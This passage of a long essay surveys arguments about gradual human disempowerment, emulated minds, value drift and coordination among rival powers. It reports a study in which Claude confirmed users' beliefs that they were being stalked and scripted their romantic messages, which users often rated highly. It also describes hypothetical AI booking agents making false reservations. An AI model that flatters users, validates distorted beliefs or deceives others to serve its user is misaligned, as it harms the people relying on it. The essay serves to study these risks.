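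The researchers usually couldn't tell from a conversation what a user's values were, so they mainly looked for the potential for such harm. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

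| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
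| The same, in conversations about health or about society and culture | about 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In some severe cases Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies or criminals were stalking them. In others it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent messages like these regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

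These cases are rare, and Anthropic says that Claude's influence in such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. But at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are also rough. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

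Users often seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though a change in who gives feedback could explain it. The ratings give a reason to doubt that loyal AI would protect people, since a company that trains a model to please its users may teach it to make decisions for people that they would be better off making themselves.

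None of this measures gradual disempowerment directly. The study covers single conversations, so it can't track a user over the years or detect regret that she never typed. It also doesn't compare Claude with human advisers, who flatter people and give bad advice too. The study's two lead authors were working at Anthropic when they wrote it, and two other authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

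A person could get excellent advice from AI all her life and still lose her job and her leverage over the government. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if it affects someone's beliefs, values or ability to act on them. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is navigating by GPS instead of by the stars. For Kulveit and colleagues, losing a skill that others need can matter a great deal, because being needed gives people influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two problems could be connected. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the AI distorts what those teams produce, more and more important work will fail to reflect human values.

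Better measurements may come. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was helping to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index will be hard to construct because someone has to define what a whole group of people wants and estimate what would have happened if they had wanted something else. Duvenaud was also helping to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930, so that researchers could check the models' predictions of the headlines of 1940. If the method worked, they could use models trained on text up to the present to forecast the future. But the method would be hard to test on the question that matters most here, because no large state in the historical record could do without its people.

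## Would such a future be bad?

Someone who recoils from a world of ems, merged minds or idle rentiers may be making any of three complaints:

- The welfare complaint is that the beings in that world might feel nothing, or might have poor lives.
- The values complaint is that they might not care about the things we care about.
- The choice complaint is that nobody chose the result.

Each complaint can hold without the others. Suppose humanity votes, after a long and careful debate, to upload everyone. The uploads argue, fall in love and keep their promises as the originals did, but none of them is conscious. People chose that world and its inhabitants act on human values, but none of them can enjoy it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the rulers planned their society and the drugged citizens are happy, but most readers are appalled by how little the citizens want. If most people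 alive today have good lives and care about things their ancestors would recognise, only the complaint about choice applies to the modern world, since nobody decided that there should be industrial societies.

Proof that ems are conscious would therefore not answer an objection to their values, and a world vote would not answer the concern that ems will suffer.

### Would anyone feel anything?

Caplan's view of the ems shows how much can depend on whether they are conscious. Caplan (2016) expects most ems to be effectively slaves with little personality. He thinks the law wouldn't treat them as human, and that employers could use cheap copies to find out how hard an em can work. An employer could run a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieved, and then torture any later copy that achieved less.

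Yet Caplan calls this "a great outcome", because he doubts that ems would be conscious. Humans would be extremely rich and, if he is right, the ems would feel nothing. In another post for Econlib (2016), he wrote that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". So the same society could be very good or very bad depending on whether ems are conscious, which an observer could not tell by watching it.

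Hanson's *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) replies that slavery is possible but that there is no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. It argues that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, while ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody thinks torture would make those people more productive. McCluskey added in a comment on Caplan's post that an owner who checked his ems once a day would see each worker only once every three or four of the worker's subjective years, which he compared to employing sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. These points make routine torture less likely, but they don't help settle whether ems would feel it.

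Humans might not get their great outcome either. In his longer review for Econlib, Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because roughly a hundred generations would pass each year. Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their property, with few guarantees.

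The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel shares Caplan's doubt about machine consciousness but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he argues that intelligence can exist without consciousness, so conscious experience could die out in a future full of intelligent machines. He relies on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules in books. Hoel cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18 per cent of philosophers said the room understands Chinese. He adds that under integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness he helped develop, a computer simulating a brain might feel nothing even if it behaved exactly like the original.

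The survey is weaker support than he suggests. A philosopher can deny that a man with a rulebook understands Chinese and still think that a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain would be conscious. Integrated information theory is also just one of several competing theories of consciousness. Still, Hoel's evidence shows that unconscious ems are a serious possibility, so the welfare complaint is worth worrying about.

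*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace about whether competition could preserve consciousness if customers wanted it. Hanson guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for an artificial cook or chauffeur that had experiences, and that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace thought people might prefer servants with no experiences. Hanson also said that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. If so, customers who pay the extra 5 per cent can't check what they have bought, and a manufacturer that finds a cheaper way to fake experience will undercut one that provides it.

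### Could a crowded world of work be a good one?

If ems are conscious, Hanson thinks the existence of a great many of them could be very good. In his 2006 exchange with Hughes, he said that creating someone with a life worth living is morally good, and that he is glad others created him. A policy that raised em wages by preventing most ems from existing would therefore be a large moral loss, though he didn't think this necessarily settled the matter.

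This reasoning can lead to what philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion". Suppose each person has a score for how good their life is, with zero for a life just barely not worth living. Ten billion people with a score of 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion ems with a score of 1 have a total of two trillion, so anyone who simply adds up welfare must prefer the ems. Most people find this hard to accept. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Hughes replied that we should make whoever will exist as happy as possible, but that we have no duty to bring anyone into existence and people who might exist have no rights.

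This disagreement is very old, and neither side has a decisive argument. Hanson's case also depends on the ems' lives being worth living. If Caplan's darker description is right and each em's score is minus 1, the same two trillion ems make the world far worse than an empty one. With so many ems, a small error about the quality of each life becomes a large error in the total.

Alexander's review accepted most of what Hanson predicted about an em society but doubted its worth. He expected employers to suppress ems' sexual desire and give them the software equivalent of stimulants, until they thought only about the task in front of them. A boss might control the part of an em's mind that produces pleasure. Alexander wasn't sure what it would mean for such a worker to be conscious, since it would do nothing interesting with its consciousness. He granted that a utilitarian would find it hard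 to object if everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day, which suggests that his deeper complaint was about values.

Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016) argues partly from Alexander's own life. Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time, which made him the sort of person an em economy would copy. Hanson doubted that drugs to stop him thinking about sex or letting his mind wander would make him much more productive, because breaks help people work, mind-wandering helps them notice hidden problems, and love helps them form alliances. Hanson also wrote that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and he couldn't see why similar ems should have worthless lives.

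Hanson is right that a life full of work can be a good one. His claim that competition would spare love and daydreaming is weaker, because it holds only while they help an em's work enough to justify the computing power they use. A reader pointed out under his post that a company would switch to an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power. Hanson offered no assurance beyond the early em era.

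### Should we mind if our descendants are strange?

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson responds to the values complaint by arguing that our descendants were always going to be strange to us. He claims that human cultures vary enormously, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three claims are true, people will soon have very different values from ours even without AI, and some of us may live to see them in charge.

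Past changes were large. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson listed for the writer Zvi Mowshowitz some that would have upset people in the ancient world. We have abandoned their gods, talk back to authority, care more about romance than duty to family, and show less respect for our elders and ancestors. Most people would probably have voted against such changes if they had seen them coming, yet few of us want to reverse them.

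Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). By "genes" he means anything in us that shapes how our descendants behave, and he thinks most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now training AI systems to express traits such as friendship, humour and a love of liberty, which the systems may pass on to others they help build. He therefore considers them our descendants, and thinks that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He compares fighting them to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people in space one day outnumber those who stayed.

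He also thinks it would be unfair to decide for our descendants what they may become. People in 1960 would have done badly at deciding what all later computers could be like, because they had to build computers to learn what computers were good for. He also asks those who want to preserve human values whether it would matter if a favourite song disappeared but people still liked hip hop, if hip hop disappeared but people still liked music, or if music gave way to some other difficult and expressive art. He sees no principle for deciding which of these changes would go too far.

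This is a strong case against panic about change, but parts of it prove less than Hanson wants. Evolution explains which traits spread, but that doesn't give anyone a duty to help them spread. A couple who use contraception may be making an evolutionary mistake by his standard without making a moral one. Past changes may also have altered people less than he thinks. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he finds human nature largely constant, and Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction.

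### Why the problem is wider than AI

Grace agrees with Hanson that losing control of future values is a general problem, but she thinks it is worth worrying about. She has written that people alive today control nearly everything, but power could pass in many ways to those who want something else. Robots might have unfamiliar aims. Ems would begin with human values, but their owners could edit them to be more useful. Parents who chose their children's genes might ask for a stronger work ethic. Even if every parent wanted a child just like themselves, the families with the most children would have the most influence on the next generation's values. A new institution could also shift power between selfish and generous people without changing anyone's values.

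She also points out that change has been limited until now because each human generation has been genetically much like the last, so culture has always shaped the same sort of creature. Genetic engineering could remove that limit without any AI. Hanson's history of changing customs therefore can't fully reassure us, because all of it happened while the limit held.

Hanson says that people who fear AI but accept strange human descendants are merely favouring their own kind. In an essay on the fear of AIs as "other", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear, such as a willingness to murder. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AI to fit into the human economy to the claim that its values will resemble ours.

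But suppose Hanson is right about humans, and without AI their values would drift until they made a world we would find worthless even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who wants the future to have value should then want more control over it.

Hanson often asks whether we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test. Beings whose only aim was to create suffering would also be glad we had left their values alone. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, if they could think it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps a good enough argument would have convinced him it was wrong. If so, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to stop later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't use this defence of past change, because he thinks arguments played little part in causing it.

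Carlsmith wants room for moral progress that we would endorse after reflection, and he doesn't conclude that each generation should impose its opinions on the next. He remains uneasy about one generation shaping what all later ones want, but he distinguishes this from brainwashing. If a boulder is about to hit a button that would create Sally, and someone diverts it so that it creates Bill instead, nobody has tampered with Sally's mind.

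### Hoel's case for staying human

Alexander put the values complaint bluntly. His values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his, and he would make great sacrifices to defend them. Hoel goes further and treats keeping humanity human as a moral principle in its own right. His "Shakespeare Test" asks whether Shakespeare's plays would still reflect anything in a future civilisation, and whether its members could still appreciate them. People could live for centuries on other planets and pass. Hoel thinks three other kinds of future would fail:

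- **Genetically designed people.** Parents would choose intelligence, beauty and drive over empathy, because empathy mainly benefits others. The biologist E. O. Wilson writes the condition for an altruistic gene to spread as *rb* + *Be* > *c*. Here *rb* is the benefit to relatives, weighted by how closely related they are, *Be* is the benefit to the wider group, and *c* is the cost to the individual. Parents designing a child would have little reason to pay *c* for the sake of *Be*.
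- **Unconscious AI.** A machine that praised *Hamlet* would appreciate it no more than a wall with the same words painted on it.
- **A group mind.** Billions of separate lives might collapse into one stream of experience. Hoel notes that we are each a group mind made of neurons, and that as far as we know the neurons experience nothing.

The test captures what many people fear, but Hoel undermines it by saying that human ethics can't judge inhuman societies, because we have no idea what murder would mean to a digital mind with endless copies. If he is right, we can't call such societies horrors either. The philosopher Søren Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, also concludes that it is nearly impossible to judge whether a posthuman future is desirable, which counts as much against Hoel's alarm as against the optimists.

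Hoel admits that a human future would be grim in its own way, with racism, religious wars and perhaps another holocaust. One of his readers wanted to edit out the human habit of caring more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe tomorrow. People without that habit might find some of Shakespeare's characters hard to understand, but their world could easily be better than ours.

### Does enhancement make people freer?

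Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, deny that this kind of change must take away anyone's individual agency. A person with a better memory, a longer life and a choice of bodies can do more of what she wants, so on their view enhancement would leave her freer than any human has ever been.

A new enhancement adds to people's freedom when those who decline it keep roughly the options they had before. If a deaf woman gets an implant that lets her hear, her neighbours lose nothing. But an accountant whose rivals all have brain implants can no longer keep her job without one. She has gained the option of getting an implant but lost an option she preferred, so the implant has not added to her freedom.

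Losing an old option doesn't always make people less free overall. Someone who refuses to learn to read can hardly compete for work today, yet few people think mass literacy made us less free, because it gave people many more options than it took away. An enhancement could do the same, but not if it mainly helps each worker keep up with the others.

Even Hughes, who supports enhancement, relies on collective control to guard against this danger. In Hanson and Hughes, he proposed laws that would ban loyalty drugs, limit everyone to fifty hours of work a week whatever stimulants they took, and make uploads spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. He warned that without such laws, people could gradually become drones in a hive and lose their individual agency.

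Hughes was less protective of people who refuse enhancement. He thinks society should accommodate disabled workers, but that the case for doing so is weaker if they have turned down a cure. He said the same of future humans who reject enhancement, and Hanson agreed about humans who decline to become uploads, which are cheaper to support. Someone who refused to change could lose both her job and her claim to help as a result. Hughes did see that calling everyone who stays biological undeserving would cause political trouble, and he wanted a better way for the two groups to live together.

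### When would it be an existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe either kills off humanity or permanently and drastically reduces how good its future can be. Competition could cause the second kind through value erosion, even if everyone survived and many people were content. Whether this would happen depends largely on how closely a society's ability to compete matches its worth, and on how much better the best futures are than merely good ones.

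In a simple model, a million possible future societies each have a score for fitness and a score for quality. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest quality score will be about 4.9. Competition selects the fittest society instead of the one with the highest quality, and the fittest society's likely quality depends on the correlation between the two scores.

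| Correlation between fitness and quality | Expected quality score of the fittest society | Share of the best society's value, if each point adds 10 per cent | Share of the best society's value, if each point multiplies value by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 79% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 63% | 0.001% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between a society's fitness and its goodness, the fittest society is still better than about 99 per cent of the others. If the best futures are only somewhat better than good ones, competition forfeits about a fifth of the possible value, which is a loss but not a catastrophe. If the best futures are vastly better, it forfeits more than 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a pleasant future could still count as a catastrophe if far better ones were possible.

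People dispute every premise of this argument. Hanson thinks that much of what we value survives because it is useful, which would make the correlation high. He would consider it even higher if value depends mainly on the number of lives worth living, because competition among ems is very good at producing large populations. If Shulman is right about patient colonists, competition might not select strongly among values, and the outcome would depend mostly on what the first colonists wanted.

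Nobody has shown that the best futures are vastly better than good ones. The loss would be small if a safe, free and happy civilisation is already close to the best possible, but large if a slightly different kind of mind could have experiences thousands of times more valuable than ours.

The loss must also be permanent, but a competitive world might keep changing. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Daniel Faggella reports Hanson's warning that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will replace the present world order unless humanity radically changes course. If successors keep replacing one another, no single bad outcome has to last.

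Finally, an unchosen future is a catastrophe only if people could have chosen a much better one, and would have. In the table, a generation that took control and chose a society at random would get an average quality score of zero. Competition does better than that whenever fitness and quality are positively correlated. Hanson suspects that past generations would have chosen badly, and in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* he attributes progress partly to their ignorance of what was coming. Carlsmith hopes that people would choose well if they reflected first and left room to change their minds.

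## What would it take to steer the process?

Even people who agreed on the future they wanted would have to steer the world toward it while others did whatever benefited them most. Bostrom asks how they could do this if evolution leads by default to one of his two scenarios, in which minds either outsource all their faculties or do nothing but work.

Bostrom first deals with two excuses for doing nothing. One is that the minds that win deserve the world because they are fitter. He replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be good. The other excuse is that resistance is hopeless because evolution always favours the fittest. But which minds are fittest depends partly on laws and institutions, which people can change.

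People would have to act together to keep their leisure and do their own thinking. If only some did, the others would multiply faster and eventually take over, even if they started as a small minority. Bostrom sees two ways to prevent this. People could stop the more ruthless minds from coming into existence, or change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and live for more than work, can thrive.

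### Preventing unwanted minds

Advanced societies could probably prevent accidental mutations by checking copies and screening embryos, but not the drift in values that comes with learning and growing up. To prevent that drift too, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any social reorganisation. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it would be undesirable in itself.

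In a footnote he suggests a gentler safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to undo the change within a set time. This would help someone who adjusts her brain in small steps and approves of each only because of the last, since an unchanged version of her would judge the result. But the pact would protect only those who wanted protection, and it would not slow down their rivals.

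Perfect prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would already be willing to copy themselves without limit. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen. He therefore rejects prevention as a main strategy but would still use it against specific dangers. A government could, for example, ban building a powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

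### Making a good life pay

Bostrom's other option is to arrange society so that eudaemonic agents have at least some niche in which they are the fittest. He thinks calling this helping the weak would be misleading, because how a society is set up partly determines who is strong. For example, an inventor who gets rich in a country with patents might starve in one without them.

Governments wouldn't have to hold back every kind of non-eudaemonic agent. People benefit from many species that don't threaten them, and uploads could benefit from machines in the same way. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 90 of 100 units of wealth. Robots without feelings then start businesses, and total wealth grows to 1,000 units, of which the eudaemonic agents own 200. Their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 20 per cent, but their wealth has more than doubled. Bostrom would count this as an improvement, because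 he wants to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents own, or at least keep those resources from falling to zero. Anyone who also wants those agents to keep control of the future would have to worry about their share.

The simplest tool would be a ban on outsourcing. Bostrom thinks a ban would be costly, since he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. Suppose an upload gets 5 per cent more done by renting a bookkeeping module, and ten times as much done by renting a chemistry module. A ban would lose both gains. With a 20 per cent tax on the output of rented modules, uploads would find it cheaper to do their own bookkeeping than to rent a module, but they would still rent the chemistry module, and the revenue could pay for the subsidy. If whole minds were still being outcompeted, the government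 could raise the rate.

A tax would be hard to administer because inspectors would have to distinguish a rented module from a skill the upload had learned. It also suits some dangers better than others. Bostrom would tax the two kinds of agent differently and perhaps ban the creation of the most dangerous types.

### Why the market might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending on music and friendship could replace a subsidy. An economist might expect it to, because people who value these things will spend their own money on them, just as they now pay for holidays without the government taxing investment to encourage them.

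The first is theft. He expects some robbery in both directions, but the less productive side would probably lose more than it gained.

The second is that values may not last. Some eudaemonic agents will change their minds, or have descendants who want something else. If one in a thousand abandons eudaemonic values in each generation and none returns to them, 37 per cent of the original group's descendants will still be eudaemonic after 1,000 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. For minds that copy themselves every few days, 5,000 generations might take less than a century.

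Bostrom's third reason is that the long-term survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay up to $1,000 to guarantee that such agents exist in the distant future, and the guarantee would cost only $500 each. They would all be better off if they all paid. But one person's $500 makes almost no difference to the outcome, so each of them spends it on something else.

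The free-rider problem is the strongest of the three because it arises even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. A government could solve it with a tax that everyone must pay. Changing values are harder to deal with, since the values of the voters and officials who set the tax could change too.

### Why Bostrom thinks it would take a singleton

A country that taxed outsourcing would be poorer than one that didn't. The tax might protect eudaemonic citizens from competition with their neighbours, but selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Countries that pursued only production would outgrow the others, which would eventually have to give up their policy or lose their influence. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

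An invented example shows how a small difference in growth adds up. A restrained group starts with 90 per cent of the world's resources and grows at 2 per cent a year. Its rival has the other 10 per cent and grows at 3 per cent.

| Years | Restrained group's share | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 100 | 77% | 7 times |
| 225 | 50% | 86 times |
| 500 | 6% | about 20,000 times |

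Nobody has attacked the restrained group, and it has become extremely rich, but it has gone from running the world to being a minor power. If a year's growth took only a week, as it might among uploads, the group would lose its majority in a little over four years.

A government with authority over both groups could stop this fairly cheaply. If it took 30 per cent of the rival's growth each year and gave it to the restrained group, both groups would grow at 2.1 per cent a year and their shares would stay at 90 and 10 per cent. Without such a government, the restrained group would have to persuade its rival to pay.

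The example also depends on the gap lasting. If both economies reached a physical limit and stopped growing after a century, the restrained group would keep 77 per cent. The gap might close if the restrained group could copy most of its rival's methods without giving up what it cared about.

But a country might give up its values long before it lost its lead. Bostrom expects powers that foresee being overtaken to cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance. Governments already worry about falling behind. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Trump administration recalls how industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and says it is "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" through faster innovation, construction and deregulation.

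Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires only that a singleton can prevent threats to its own existence and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could leave almost everything else to the people who live there. A singleton might even be a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed the code, and could tell who else did, the rest would have a selfish reason to join.

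A singleton would have to govern everyone within reach. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies in space. To keep control of its own colonies, a singleton could send only settlers who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on to their descendants. It could also delay settling space until it knew how to ensure this. It would also have to prevent any challenge from inside, which the drift in values would make harder.

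Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He notes that people have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from bands of foragers to states and international bodies. He expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to establish, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. He doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build one now, since it could become a permanent tyranny.

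### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks a world government is only one of three things that could prevent an evolutionary future.

- **World government.** A single state could ban practices that pay but that hardly anyone wants.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent states could agree to avoid such practices and make sure that everyone complied.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group could protect itself so cheaply that it could ignore what its competitors did.

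He disagrees with Bostrom less than it seems, because an alliance strong and stable enough to restrain every country would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The real difference between them is defensive advantage, which would let people live as they liked without anyone being in charge of the world.

None of the three would guarantee that humanity chose its future. A world government could let competition continue, or fail to foresee where its policies would lead. Assadi says that choosing the future would require a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he leaves open whether anyone could have it.

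### How a world government might arise

Assadi agrees with Bostrom that the largest units of organisation have grown over time, in both human history and the history of life. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a future one might not last. Even a world government that survived a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

States might voluntarily give up power to a world government. At present, international bodies have to rely mainly on rewards and mild penalties. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't send in troops. A world government might also come from a movement that nobody has heard of yet. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state will ever control the whole Middle East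 and North Africa. She would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires, but would have missed the rise of Islam.

Conquest is another possibility, especially if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world GDP to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. The last figure is somewhat high, because a country that started at 15 per cent and grew as much as Britain did relative to everyone else would end up with about 75 per cent.

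*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how the leading country in AI could come to control more than 99 per cent of world output. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Space might allow a country to go further, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. But it isn't clear that a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could seize nearly all of the solar system, and without such a winner-takes-all effect, space would only preserve the country's existing lead.

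A country could also produce most of the world's output without ruling the world. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argues that even a small nation with a big enough head start in AI could outgrow the rest if they didn't attack it or cut off its trade. The other countries would have good reason to do both. A country with nuclear weapons can also resist a much richer one. Assadi's example is North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence.

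### What the fishers of Alanya did

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state manages it or turns it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users had found another way. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) describes a small fishery at Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast of Turkey, where about 100 fishers were competing for the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade trying out rules, and arrived at these:

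1. Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable spot, with enough space between spots that one boat's nets don't block the fish from reaching the next.
2. They draw lots for their starting places.
3. Every day until January each boat moves one spot to the east, and from January to May one spot to the west, so everyone gets a turn at the best places.

The rotation makes the rules easy to enforce. A fisher who has a good spot today will be there at dawn, so anyone who tries to steal it will find him there. The others will take his side because they will want the same support when their turn comes. When someone broke the rules, the fishers usually settled it at the coffeehouse.

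Kaivanto (2018) analyses lotteries like this as what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. All the players follow a shared random signal, here the draw, and none can gain by ignoring it if the others follow it. He finds that such lotteries are fair and raise the total value the fishers can expect from the fishery.

Assadi's claim that the system required no outside power is slightly too strong. Ostrom mentions that national law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and that the fishers left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the police each year. But the fishers did the policing themselves. *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University's SES Library, says the agreement wasn't legally binding and that fishers enforced it with social pressure and sometimes threats of violence. The system could also adapt. In 1983, when there were 37 boats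 for 34 spots, those who drew blanks mended their nets or fished with lines until a spot came free. The case file reports that no later account of the fishery could be found, so it is unclear how long the arrangement lasted.

Many similar groups fail. Acheson (2011) notes that Ostrom also studied systems that had collapsed, including other fisheries in Turkey. She thought groups may fail because their members can't communicate or build trust, because powerful members profit from the existing disorder, or because outside changes come too fast for people to adjust.

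All of these obstacles would be worse in a contest between countries over brain implants or AI. A hundred fishers can meet in a coffeehouse and watch one another from their boats, while a laboratory can work in secret. A fisher who cheats gains only one day's catch, but a country that secretly gave its engineers implants might grow more powerful every year, until nobody could punish it. States have occasionally cooperated well without a world government, for example to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but no country could have gained control of the future by continuing to use those chemicals.

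### Why rivals fail to make a deal

Some rivals fail to agree because they miscalculate or lose their tempers. Assadi's example is the First World War, which Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided if their leaders had foreseen how big it would be. Better advice, perhaps from AI, could prevent some of these mistakes. But even perfectly rational rivals can fail to make a deal that would benefit both, and Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why.

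One obstacle is asymmetric information, where each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose two countries are quarrelling over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If both think the stronger country would win 60 per cent of the time, it can expect 50 from fighting and its rival can expect 30. Both should prefer any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 to a war. Now suppose the stronger country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85 per cent. It will refuse anything under 75, while its rival, who doesn't know about the weapon, will offer no more than 70. The stronger country could reveal the weapon, but then its rival might find a defence against it.

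Technology might help with this. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A country might one day use one to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without revealing where they are. A reliable lie detector would let a leader prove that she was determined to fight, although today's are not reliable enough. The same tools could help countries check that nobody was breaking a treaty on implants. However, Assadi warns that technology might instead make deception easier, and he thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

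The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which arises when a country can't bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose the weaker country accepts that it would probably lose, and hands over 60 per cent of the territory. Its rival is now stronger and can demand the rest. Even if the rival intends to stop at 60 per cent, it can't guarantee that it will still intend to in ten years.

Companies solve this problem with contracts that courts enforce, but no court can force a powerful state to comply. Jon Hovi and colleagues, writing about climate treaties, proposed that countries put large sums in escrow before a treaty begins and lose the money if they break it. This could work when cheating brings a limited gain, but it would be much less useful against a technology that promised dominance over everyone else, because no deposit could outweigh that gain. Someone would also have to keep the money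 safe from a country that had become strong enough to take it back.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce an agreement on their makers. The rivals would have to trust a machine that their enemies had helped to design, and Assadi gives a good reason for doubt. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked for harmless-looking software that could cheat in a nuclear inspection. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping the real ones.

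Some writers expect advanced AI systems to overcome all these difficulties by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so they can't break a promise. If these writers are right, an evolutionary future is unlikely. Assadi isn't convinced, because the code of a very large neural network might be no easier for the AI to read or change than our brains are for us.

Greater capability might not make AI systems more cooperative either. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI reservation services that make false bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people go without dinner, although every system has done its job perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a group of capable agents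 can settle into many stable patterns, some much worse than others, and that greater intelligence doesn't by itself ensure a good one.

Coordination would also be easier if people wanted the same things. Assadi thinks their values might converge if many political disagreements turn out to be about facts, or if careful thought leads people towards the same moral views. Richer people may also have less reason to fight, because each extra dollar matters less to them. But this depends on current human psychology, and competition could favour minds that are never satisfied.

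### Living out of reach

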